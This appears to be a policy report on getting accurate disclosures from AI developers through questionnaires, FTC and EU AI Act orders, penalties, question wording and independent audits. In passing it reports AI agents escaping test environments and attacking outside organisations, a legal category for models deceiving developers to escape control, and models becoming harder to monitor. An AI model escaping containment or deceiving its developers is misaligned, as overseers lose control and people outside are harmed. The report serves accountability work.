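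When the institute asked OpenAI how independent its testers were, the company listed two government institutes and the nonprofit METR as having no financial ties to it. It left Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio off that list, which implies that it had paid them. OpenAI added that it has the final say over what it reports from these tests in its own documents.

Other answers avoid the question. The institute asked roughly how many technical staff work on each safety team. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI named its teams and projects, and Anthropic linked to its research pages. Both companies must know roughly how many people they employ on safety, and that number would let outsiders compare them.

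The question on emergencies listed specific measures to tick, such as having held a full live drill in the past 12 months. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose "Other". OpenAI wrote several paragraphs on its procedures, including a useful example of a faulty model update that it had reversed, but did not say whether it had held a drill. Anthropic referred readers to three of its documents. "Other" can be an honest choice when none of the options fits, but here it left readers to research the answer to a yes-or-no question themselves.

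In its answer on internal safeguards, OpenAI described a system that monitors "all standard internal coding agent deployments". The two employees who warned executives about weak monitoring were talking about tests, so both accounts can be true if a test run does not count as a "standard" deployment. The institute had asked about wide internal use, not tests, so OpenAI did not dodge the question. But a reader could easily have concluded from the answer that OpenAI was monitoring all its agents.

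Google DeepMind contradicted itself when the institute asked whether each company had released the same version of its model that it had put through its final safety tests. Google ticked the option saying it had changed the model afterwards and had described all the changes in its documentation. In the text box, it explained that the changes were very minor and that the summary for the model in question, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did not mention them. It added that a fuller report on the previous version did meet the standard. Anyone who counted only the ticked boxes would have recorded the wrong answer. The published table also prints this explanation, including its references to Google's model, in OpenAI's column, which looks like a copying error.

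The institute asked which concerns each company's whistleblowing policy explicitly covers. One option, misleading regulators, the public or evaluators about what an AI system can do, matters especially to anyone who sends companies questions. Anthropic and Meta ticked it, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI's policy covers breaches of the law and safety concerns, so it may still protect an employee who reports such conduct, but the employee would have to work that out.

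As NIST did with its questions on agents, the institute let companies skip any question and told them to leave out confidential information, so almost any blank answer could have an innocent explanation.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments also have a voluntary questionnaire. In 2023, through the Hiroshima process, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has collected and published developers' accounts of how they follow the code. The questions include how a developer identifies risks, protects its systems and handles incidents.

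Nobody checks whether the answers are true. The OECD does not rank the companies, so they have less reason to exaggerate but also less reason to be specific. The answers are useful mainly as dated public statements that investigators can compare with later evidence.

A company can also improve its standing in one unverified exercise by completing another. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies credit for submitting a report under the Hiroshima framework, because the institute treats submission as a sign of commitment to transparency.

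### Older evidence from climate questionnaires

Companies have answered climate questionnaires for much longer. Since the early 2000s, CDP, a nonprofit once called the Carbon Disclosure Project, has asked large companies about their greenhouse gas emissions on behalf of investors. It publishes grades and can give an F to a company that doesn't provide enough of the requested data.

*Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Depoers, Jeanjean and Jérôme, 2016) compared the emissions that large listed French companies gave CDP with those in their own corporate reports. The totals in the corporate reports were lower on average. Companies choose what to include in their own reports, which they write for a wide audience, whereas CDP chooses the questions it asks and its readers are mainly investors. Comparisons of this kind are still rare in AI.

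A lower total can still be correct. The heater maker might report 100,000 tonnes of emissions from all its factories to CDP, but print 70,000 tonnes in its annual report because that report covers only its European plants. Both figures would be correct, but someone who read only the annual report would underestimate the company's emissions unless the company clearly stated which plants the figure covered.

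An AI company's figures for a single activity can differ even more widely. In the 2025 transparency index, Meta reported that training its Llama 4 models had caused 1,999 tons of emissions by one method and zero by another. The higher figure is based on the electricity grids where the computers ran, while the zero accounts for Meta's purchases of clean power. Meta published both numbers, but if the question had not specified a method, a company could have given only the zero and still told the truth.

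Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016), in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, studied how companies choose which kinds of environmental harm to report. Their data covered 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries, from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant items each company disclosed with the share of its estimated environmental damage those items represented. A company that discloses eight of its ten kinds of pollution looks 80% open, even if the two it leaves out cause 70% of its damage.

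The more damaging companies were less likely to disclose selectively, particularly in countries that exposed them to more scrutiny and to global norms. This is encouraging for people who run scorecards, because it suggests that attention can limit selective disclosure among the companies that do the most damage. But the study is observational, and heavy polluters may disclose their worst emissions because regulators and neighbours already know about them, so hiding the figures would gain them little.

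The evidence on AI is less encouraging. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. AI developers can withhold important figures with less risk than factory owners that someone else will supply them, because outsiders can measure a factory's smoke but can only estimate what happens inside a data centre.

The method used by Marquis and colleagues also shows a weakness in the transparency index, which gives every indicator one point. A developer gets the same credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for disclosing its main sources of licensed data, which only IBM did. Companies tend to get the points that are easier to earn. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues found that 12 of 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five had published an evaluation of unintended harms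 and only four had published one of deliberate misuse.

### What a score measures

The transparency index scores companies on whether they disclose figures, not on whether those figures agree, so a high score does not mean that a company's disclosures are true. In its 2024 figures, the company Writer reported that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, a total of 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running continuously for 74 days make about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the stated total. Perhaps only half the chips were running at any one time, or perhaps someone made a mistake.

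The AI Safety Index has the same limit, although its reviewers also judge the quality of a company's practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". In the 2026 edition, OpenAI received the best grade for risk assessment, a C+, for its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers. Its tests may well have been the broadest in the industry, but the reviewers had little means of seeing how safely OpenAI ran them. They could not have known about the attack on Hugging Face, which happened after they stopped collecting evidence.

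If a developer publishes the code and questions behind a test, another laboratory can rerun it and check the reported result. In 2025 only AI21 and IBM did this for tests of their models' capabilities, and only IBM did it for tests of risks. Confirming the other developers' published results would require an outside audit or access that the companies control.

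## What legal compulsion and penalties change

Companies could skip any question in the AI Safety Index survey. A compulsory order removes that option. How much more the asker learns depends on whether the order covers documents as well as written answers, and whether the likely penalty exceeds what the firm would gain by hiding something.

### What an order can demand

The FTC has two main ways to compel companies to provide information. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions in writing for a study of their industry, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of wrongdoing. For a particular investigation, it can issue a civil investigative demand, which is a subpoena. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had a similar power over developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

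| | FTC 6(b) order | FTC civil investigative demand | Commission request under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company produce? | Special reports and written answers, often with supporting documents | Documents, written answers and testimony | Documents and other information, and in some cases access to the model |
| Do the answers stay confidential? | Mostly; the FTC may publish findings but not trade secrets | Mostly, unless the case goes to court | Mostly; the Commission must protect trade secrets |
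| What does refusal cost? | A daily penalty of less than $1,000 | Nothing until a court orders compliance; then penalties for contempt | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| What does a false answer cost? | Criminal penalties, if the falsehood was deliberate | Criminal penalties, if the falsehood was deliberate | The same fine as refusal, even if the company was only negligent |

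The daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order is trivial for a large company. Congress set it at $100 in 1914, and even with adjustments for inflation, a company that refused to comply for a year would owe less than $365,000. The FTC can also ask a court to order compliance, which is a stronger threat.

The European penalty is easier to apply to a misleading answer. US prosecutors have to prove that someone knew a statement was false, which is as hard as it is with testimony to Congress. The Commission can fine a company for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer even if the company was only careless. The AI Act also makes the company fully responsible for answers its lawyers supply on its behalf.

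Legal compulsion has limits in both the EU and the US. In competition cases, EU courts have held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot make a company admit that it broke the law. In the US, an executive can refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, though a company has no such right.

### US orders to AI companies

In January 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about partnerships between AI developers and cloud computing companies. It gave them 45 days to answer. The questions covered the agreements, the reasons for them, governance rights, and decisions about new products.

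The orders went to both sides of each partnership, so the agency could compare two accounts of the same contract. It also asked what each company had told other governments on the same subjects, another way to find inconsistencies. A staff report a year later described terms such as revenue sharing and commitments by AI developers to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud services. Some of these facts were new to the public, but outsiders could not check the report against the companies' answers.

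PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures* describes a second study, which began in September 2025. The FTC asked chatbot makers about their safety practices, data handling and possible harm to children and teenagers. Both studies were small because a US agency generally needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more companies, so 6(b) studies usually cover nine or fewer.

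After AI agents attacked other organisations, the FTC turned to the stronger tool, civil investigative demands. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that it sent them to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October and had also sent demands to individuals at other, unnamed AI companies.

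A demand for documents could reveal what OpenAI omitted from its August reply to House Democrats. Whoever drafts a narrative answer chooses which events to mention and can leave some out by reading the question narrowly. A properly worded demand for all messages about safeguards in testing would cover the employees' warnings to executives, and withholding those emails would breach a specific legal duty. The agency also planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations, whose records might confirm or contradict the labs' own.

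The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so its questions may not cover everything that matters for safety. *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*, a note by the law firm FKKS, describes an earlier FTC demand for OpenAI's advertisements, its statements about the risks of its products and its research on what consumers understood. With those documents, the agency could compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew.

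### Fines for misleading answers about mergers

The European Commission has long been able to penalise companies for misleading answers in merger reviews. Companies must notify it of large deals and answer its questions, and it can fine them up to 1% of yearly turnover for incorrect or misleading information. It used this power in three well-known cases.

| Company and deal | What it told the Commission | How the truth came out | Fine | Share of deal price | Share of group's yearly turnover |
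|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, buying WhatsApp | In 2014, that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically | In 2016 WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts | €110 million (2017) | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| General Electric (GE), buying the blade maker LM Wind | In January 2017, that it was not developing an offshore wind turbine more powerful than its 6-megawatt model | A third party told the Commission that GE was offering customers a 12-megawatt turbine | €52 million (2019) | 3.5% | 0.05% |
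| Sigma-Aldrich, a chemicals company that Merck of Germany was buying | In 2015, nothing about iCap, a research project closely linked to a business it had to sell | The project came to light after the Commission had approved the merger | €7.5 million (2021) | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The percentages are rounded and based on the announced deal prices and each group's turnover in the year before the fine. For Sigma-Aldrich, the turnover is Merck's.

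The Commission found that matching accounts was already possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew it. Facebook said its errors were unintentional. The Commission concluded that Sigma-Aldrich had acted deliberately, to avoid handing the project to the buyer of the business. The legal duty to be accurate did not stop either company from giving false or misleading answers to direct questions.

Turnover is a poor guide to whether these fines exceeded what the companies expected to gain. GE's fine was a much smaller share of its turnover than Facebook's, but a much larger share of what was at stake in its deal.

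If each merger was worth 10% more to the buyer than the price, approval was worth about $1.9 billion to Facebook and €150 million to GE. Facebook's fine was about $122 million. Even if the fine had been certain, the false statement would have been profitable on average if it raised the chance of approval by more than about six percentage points. GE would have needed a rise of about 35 points. With a one in three chance of being caught, roughly the rate that Dyck and colleagues estimated for securities fraud, those thresholds fall to about two and 12 points.

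By hiding a research project, Sigma-Aldrich could expect to keep it, but the project's value is not public. The fine came six years after the deal, so at a discount rate of 8% it was equivalent to about €4.7 million when the company gave its answers. If the chance of being caught was one in three, the expected fine was about €1.6 million, and hiding the project was profitable if the project was worth more than that.

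Besides imposing fines, the Commission can withdraw an approval that a company obtained with incorrect information, which would cost the company far more. It did not withdraw approval in any of these cases. It said that the Facebook error had not affected its decision, because it had also considered what would happen if the company could match accounts. GE gained little or nothing, since the Commission learned of the new turbine during the review. GE withdrew its notification, corrected it and won approval in March 2017.

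The Commission relied on events outside its own questioning to uncover these cases. It learned the truth about GE from a third party and about Facebook from a product announcement. These cases include only companies that were caught, so they cannot show how many others answered honestly because they feared a fine.

### A duty that nobody enforces

American rules on clinical trials carry a large penalty that is not enforced in practice. Sponsors of many drug and device trials must post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine them more than $10,000 a day for posting late.

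DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial whose results had come due under the current rules. They downloaded the site's records each month from March 2018 to September 2019 and compared each trial's deadline with the date its sponsor submitted results. Of 4,209 trials, 41% met the deadline and 64% had reported by the end of the study. The rate had stopped improving by July 2018. The government had not fined any sponsors, although a trial one year late could in theory have cost its sponsor more than $3.6 million.

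DeVito and colleagues think the lack of enforcement probably explains the poor record. That is plausible, but they had no comparison group of sponsors facing real fines. Staffing probably mattered too. Companies' odds of complying were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other non-commercial sponsors outside the US government, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. A university that misses the deadline may have nobody whose job is to file the report. The study checked whether results arrived on time but not whether they were accurate.

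Something similar has happened with AI training data in Europe. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train new models, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later. In that first year, many published thin summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of these omissions may be lawful, because developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on sale when the requirement began.

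### What the AI laws leave to the company's own wording

Three laws now penalise AI developers for false statements, but each depends heavily on documents that the developers write themselves.

| Law | What it forbids | Largest penalty | What the company words for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Its account of its risks, tests and safeguards |
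| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | The framework, including the level of risk that triggers each safeguard |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | False statements, and failure to file required reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The framework, and the judgement that a reportable incident has occurred |

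Of the three rules, only the European one is tied directly to a regulator's questions. This makes omissions easier to punish, because the Commission can compare the answer with what it asked. But the Commission still has to ask the right question. If it asks only about released models, an accurate answer is complete even if it leaves out models the developer uses only internally.

SB 53 covers a developer's statements to anyone, including the public. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A false statement about a smaller break-in would probably break this rule only if it also misrepresented catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its own framework. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This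 protects honest mistakes, but it also lets the company's lawyers argue over whether a false statement was made in good faith and whether it was reasonable.

California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. Most categories of incident involve death or injury, so a developer could argue that an attack like the one on Hugging Face was not reportable. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement before reporting anything to the state. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's announcement.

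An early allegation under SB 53 shows how much the wording of a framework can matter. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI may have intended that, but it was relying on an ambiguity in its own wording. No penalty appears to have followed.

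The American penalties are also small for the largest companies. For a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue. If the chance of exposure is one in three, the fine alone deters only lies worth less than about $333,000. A European lab with €20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to €600 million. At the same odds, that would deter lies worth up to €200 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and Facebook paid less than half of what the Commission could have charged.

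General consumer law may matter more in the US for now. Curi reports that a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. That month, a federal task force on advanced AI also announced that companies across the industry must report incidents immediately.

### The Commission's questions about escaped agents

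The Commission first used its new power in late August 2026. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Many of the requests concerned copyright, according to Euractiv, while some makers of the most advanced models had to describe their security, their dealings with outside testers and how they monitor people's use of the models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026).

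Both labs had already given the Commission some documents voluntarily. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Commission's AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered, among other topics, whether the companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

In November the Commission asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), its questions included how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

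The Commission's question about the number of incidents resembles one that House Democrats asked in August and both companies left unanswered, but this time the companies face a possible fine. If they gave the Commission a count, legal compulsion was probably the main reason, though the employees' disclosures to the *New York Times* in September had also made silence harder to defend. The replies are not public, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the companies gave a count.

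Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as saying the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

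Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the exemption, but it would leave regulators unable to ask about the stage at which both companies lost control of their models. While the dispute is unresolved, a lab that thinks the exemption applies can decline to answer some questions on legal grounds. That would be more open than a vague answer, but the Commission would still lack the information until a court ruled.

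On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. Neither the plan nor the requests are findings that the companies broke the law or misled anyone.

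The Commission has few people to check what the labs tell it. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and they have to deal with many companies. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, argues that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on what developers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently. The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, but that would not show what executives knew in May.

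### How heavier penalties could backfire

Raising the penalty for false answers can make lawyers write narrower ones. Suppose the heater maker could avoid a $20 million recall either by falsely claiming "no leaks" or by truthfully stating that none of its new heaters leaked. If the fine for a false answer rises from $10 million to $200 million, the company has good reason to drop the false claim, but it will switch to the narrow statement instead of admitting the problem. The ministry is still better off, because an alert official can ask about the older heaters, though a less alert one learns no more than before.

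Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from sharing honest but uncertain information. An engineer at the heater maker might estimate that between 2% and 6% of old units leak. The ministry would want to know that, but a lawyer may worry that the figure could turn out wrong and bring a fine for negligence. It is safer for the company to say it has no reliable data. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this risk. The AI Act gives less protection because it penalises negligence, although a company that clearly labels a careful estimate as an estimate should have a good defence.

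Companies may also stop writing things down. When a US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, he criticised how far the company had gone to avoid creating a paper trail. Google had told employees to avoid certain words associated with antitrust cases and had let many internal chats be deleted automatically after a day. It was responding to the risk of antitrust lawsuits in general, so this is not direct evidence about fines for false answers. But a company that could be fined for false answers has the same reason to avoid leaving records that could be used against it.

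Legal compulsion and penalties may do the most harm to voluntary disclosure. Senator Hawley used OpenAI's own technical report against it, and Anthropic faced an FTC subpoena within three months of announcing its incidents. Anthropic has since told investors that the investigation could be costly. Another lab that finds a similar incident in its records may decide not to look for more.

Regulators can partly offset this by being more lenient with companies that come forward, as the Commission was when it took Facebook's cooperation into account in setting the fine. They can also make reporting compulsory, so that staying quiet carries a legal risk too. Compulsory reporting works only if someone else might discover the incident.

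AI labs would struggle to stop logging what their agents do, because engineers need the logs to find faults and improve the models. They could more easily stop recording what managers knew. An executive who fears a subpoena can discuss a warning by phone, and an employee who expects trouble may not put the warning in an email. Penalties are therefore more likely to reduce the written evidence about managers' decisions than the agent logs. OpenAI and Anthropic have already disclosed the least about those decisions.

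## Confidentiality, question design and outside checks

An agency or campaign group can decide who reads a firm's answers, how to word the questions and whether anyone checks the answers, though it usually cannot change the penalty for a misleading one.

### Public and private answers

If an agency publishes a company's answer, its readers can include people who know more about the subject than the official who asked. A rival may recognise an invented cost figure, and an engineer may notice that a test is missing.

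Publication also makes it harder for a firm to tell different audiences different things. Suppose the heater maker wants the ministry to believe that a new safety valve would ruin the company, and its bank to believe that the valve would cost almost nothing. It can make both claims in private letters. If it has to publish a single statement, exaggerating the cost would frighten the bank.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a speaker can sometimes be believable in public even though neither audience would have reason to believe the speaker in private. They also showed that a second audience can stop a speaker from being honest with the first. The heater maker might privately admit to the ministry that its old heaters leak, but not if customers' lawyers will read the letter.

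Aviation offers some evidence that confidentiality encourages admissions. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in US aviation. It removes names before sharing the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year. However, the reports come from individuals, who may be willing to describe a fault that their airline would prefer to hide. The waiver may also encourage reporting as much as confidentiality does.

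Companies are not necessarily franker about their motives in private letters. In *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Naurin compared public lobbying texts with letters that business lobbyists had written privately to the European Commission. He did not find the civilising effect that some political theorists expect from publicity, on the theory that a company arguing in the open has to appeal to the common good. The lobbyists appealed to wider interests in private too, perhaps because an official can't justify a decision by saying that it will raise one company's profits. Naurin studied the reasons that lobbyists gave, not the accuracy of their facts, so his result does not show which setting produces more accurate answers.

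Private letters can still reveal a position that the public has not heard. In June 2023, *TIME* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022, when the EU was negotiating its AI Act (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*). The draft law imposed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and some negotiators wanted them to cover general-purpose AI. OpenAI argued against this, writing that its GPT-3 model was not a high-risk system "by itself", though it accepted that customers could use the model for risky purposes.

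By the time the paper came out, Altman had spent weeks travelling the world calling for AI regulation, and he had asked the Senate to license the most capable models. The public and private positions were eight months apart, and they are compatible, because a company can favour strict rules for powerful future models and lighter ones for GPT-3. OpenAI's objections were not entirely secret either. Altman said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, then said it had no plans to. But someone who had heard only his general support for regulation would not have guessed that OpenAI had asked for a weaker version of a major AI law.

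An asker, such as a committee, could require public answers on matters that rivals and staff can check, such as dates and numbers of incidents, and accept answers about passwords or unrepaired security flaws in confidence. It could then publish a list of the subjects covered in confidence, so that readers would know what they were missing and the company could not tell the public that it had nothing more to say. Companies need to know the rules before they reply, because a company that expects a leak will answer in private as it would in public.

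### Rewriting a vague question

Suppose a committee asks an AI lab: "How do you make sure that your AI agents stay within their limits, and have there been any problems?" The lab could send two pages about its safety culture and mention one incident that newspapers have already covered. Every sentence might be true. A tighter version would be:

> This request covers 1 January to 30 June 2026. (a) How many times did an AI agent run by you or your contractors use a computer, account or network without permission? Include training, testing and internal use. (b) List each case, with the date it began and the date staff noticed it. (c) If there were no cases, write "none". If you have no count, write "no count" and list the cases you know of. (d) Attach your security team's incident log for the period. Mark each passage you remove and give the reason. (e) A named executive must sign this statement: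 "I have asked the heads of security, testing and research. This answer includes every case known to them."

Each change blocks a particular way of avoiding the question, but research supports some of the changes better than others.

| Change | Evasion it blocks | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Separate lettered parts | Answering the easy part and appearing to have answered everything | Indirect evidence from AI questionnaires |
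| Direct question that assumes there were cases | Leaving out bad news because nobody asked for it | Experiments with individuals |
| Stated scope (training, testing and internal use) | Reading "agents" or "problems" narrowly | Reasoning from past cases |
| Date range | Choosing a quiet period or describing only the newest model | Reasoning only |
| Named document | Writing a new summary without the awkward entries | Reasoning from past cases |
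| "None" and "no count" options | Leaving a blank that could mean anything | Reasoning from disclosure models |
| Signed statement of completeness | Claiming later that the drafter did not know | Reasoning only; a well-known study of signatures has collapsed |

The best evidence concerns direct questions. In the negotiation experiments reported in *Curtailing Deception* (Schweitzer and Croson, 1999), direct questions made people less likely to leave out bad news but could also lead them to tell more outright lies. An itemised question therefore works best when the company has something to fear from a false answer.

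Minson, VanEpps and colleagues (2018) found in *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* that people disclosed more unfavourable information when a question assumed there was a problem than when it assumed there was none or did not mention problems. This favours asking "How many times did an agent...?" over "Have there been any problems?" But the participants answered for themselves, without a legal department to review their wording.

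Researchers have put itemised questions to AI labs before. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it gave the company an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index also obtained many new facts once they sent companies a form. Neither project randomly assigned companies to open or itemised questions, so neither can show how much the format contributed. METR's greater confidence also doesn't prove that OpenAI's answers were true.

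A company's answer can also be weak because the company asked its own staff a poor question. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on risks from its models, including the risk that they would automate AI research. METR (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported its argument about automation. One weakness was a staff survey. In an updated review, METR (2026) proposed changes to the survey's framing, sample and answer options. Anyone outside a company who receives a survey result should therefore request the questionnaire and the number of respondents.

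The signature has the weakest support from research. A 2012 paper reported that people complete forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data. A signed statement may still be useful because it identifies a responsible person and gives that person a reason to ask colleagues before signing. If OpenAI had needed such a signature in August, somebody would have had to ask whether staff had warned executives about monitoring.

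Itemised questions also have drawbacks. They can miss a problem the asker has never heard of, so it makes sense to end with an open question, as the House Democrats did when they asked what OpenAI still did not know. Long lists take time to answer and give a company an excuse to be late. An asker also has to know that a document exists to request it by name, and often learns this from a former employee or an earlier disclosure.

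### Auditors in Gujarat

Precise questions produce precise answers, but those answers can still be false if no one checks them. A check may not help much if the company chooses and pays the checker.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. The plant chose and paid the auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

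The new system changed the auditors' position in several ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool.
- Independent technical teams returned to some plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Duflo and colleagues also arranged independent measurements at plants under the old audit system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

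Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the difference came from their incentives and not from selecting more honest people.

The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. This is unusually good evidence that accurate reporting can change behaviour, because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. Nobody had ordered those plants to install new equipment. They apparently expected the regulator, which had the power to shut them down, to act on honest readings.

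Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the common pool or the repeat measurements. More checking also does not always help. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) describes another experiment in Gujarat that doubled the inspection rate at some plants. Compliance improved only slightly, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violators and the extra inspections, which were randomly assigned, seldom found them.

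### Comparing reported emissions with the air

Regulators can also check reports against measurements that the companies do not control. Many US factories must report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. They may estimate the amounts, and the agency rarely verifies them. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from the agency's air monitors. The factories had reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in the same chemicals.

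This mismatch does not prove that any particular factory lied, because a monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other businesses, and its readings depend on the weather. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a test that uses only the numbers themselves. In many sets of natural measurements, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. The monitor readings followed this pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not.

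Invented numbers often break Benford's law, but so do honest estimates if people round them to convenient figures such as 50 or 500. A Benford test is therefore more useful for deciding which reports to inspect than for accusing anyone.

Outsiders have few tools like air monitors for checking on AI labs. An agent that escapes can leave traces on other people's computers, as happened with the German website, but outsiders can check most other activity only through the access the company grants.

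### Anthropic's account of its own acceleration

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to information about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, a sensitive subject. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. Such acceleration matters because models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can test them.

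Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered the models the company had by 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less confident about this than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) followed the wording through the company's later documents, including its S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it first sells shares to the public.

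| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | Original S-1 | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amended S-1 | It had missed one in the past, and might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the risk report | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
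| 9 November | Safety document for the Claude Mythos 5.2 model | That model did not meet the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amended S-1 | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries do not contradict each other, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress.

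METR could read a private version of the August report and compare what Anthropic had written internally with what it told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

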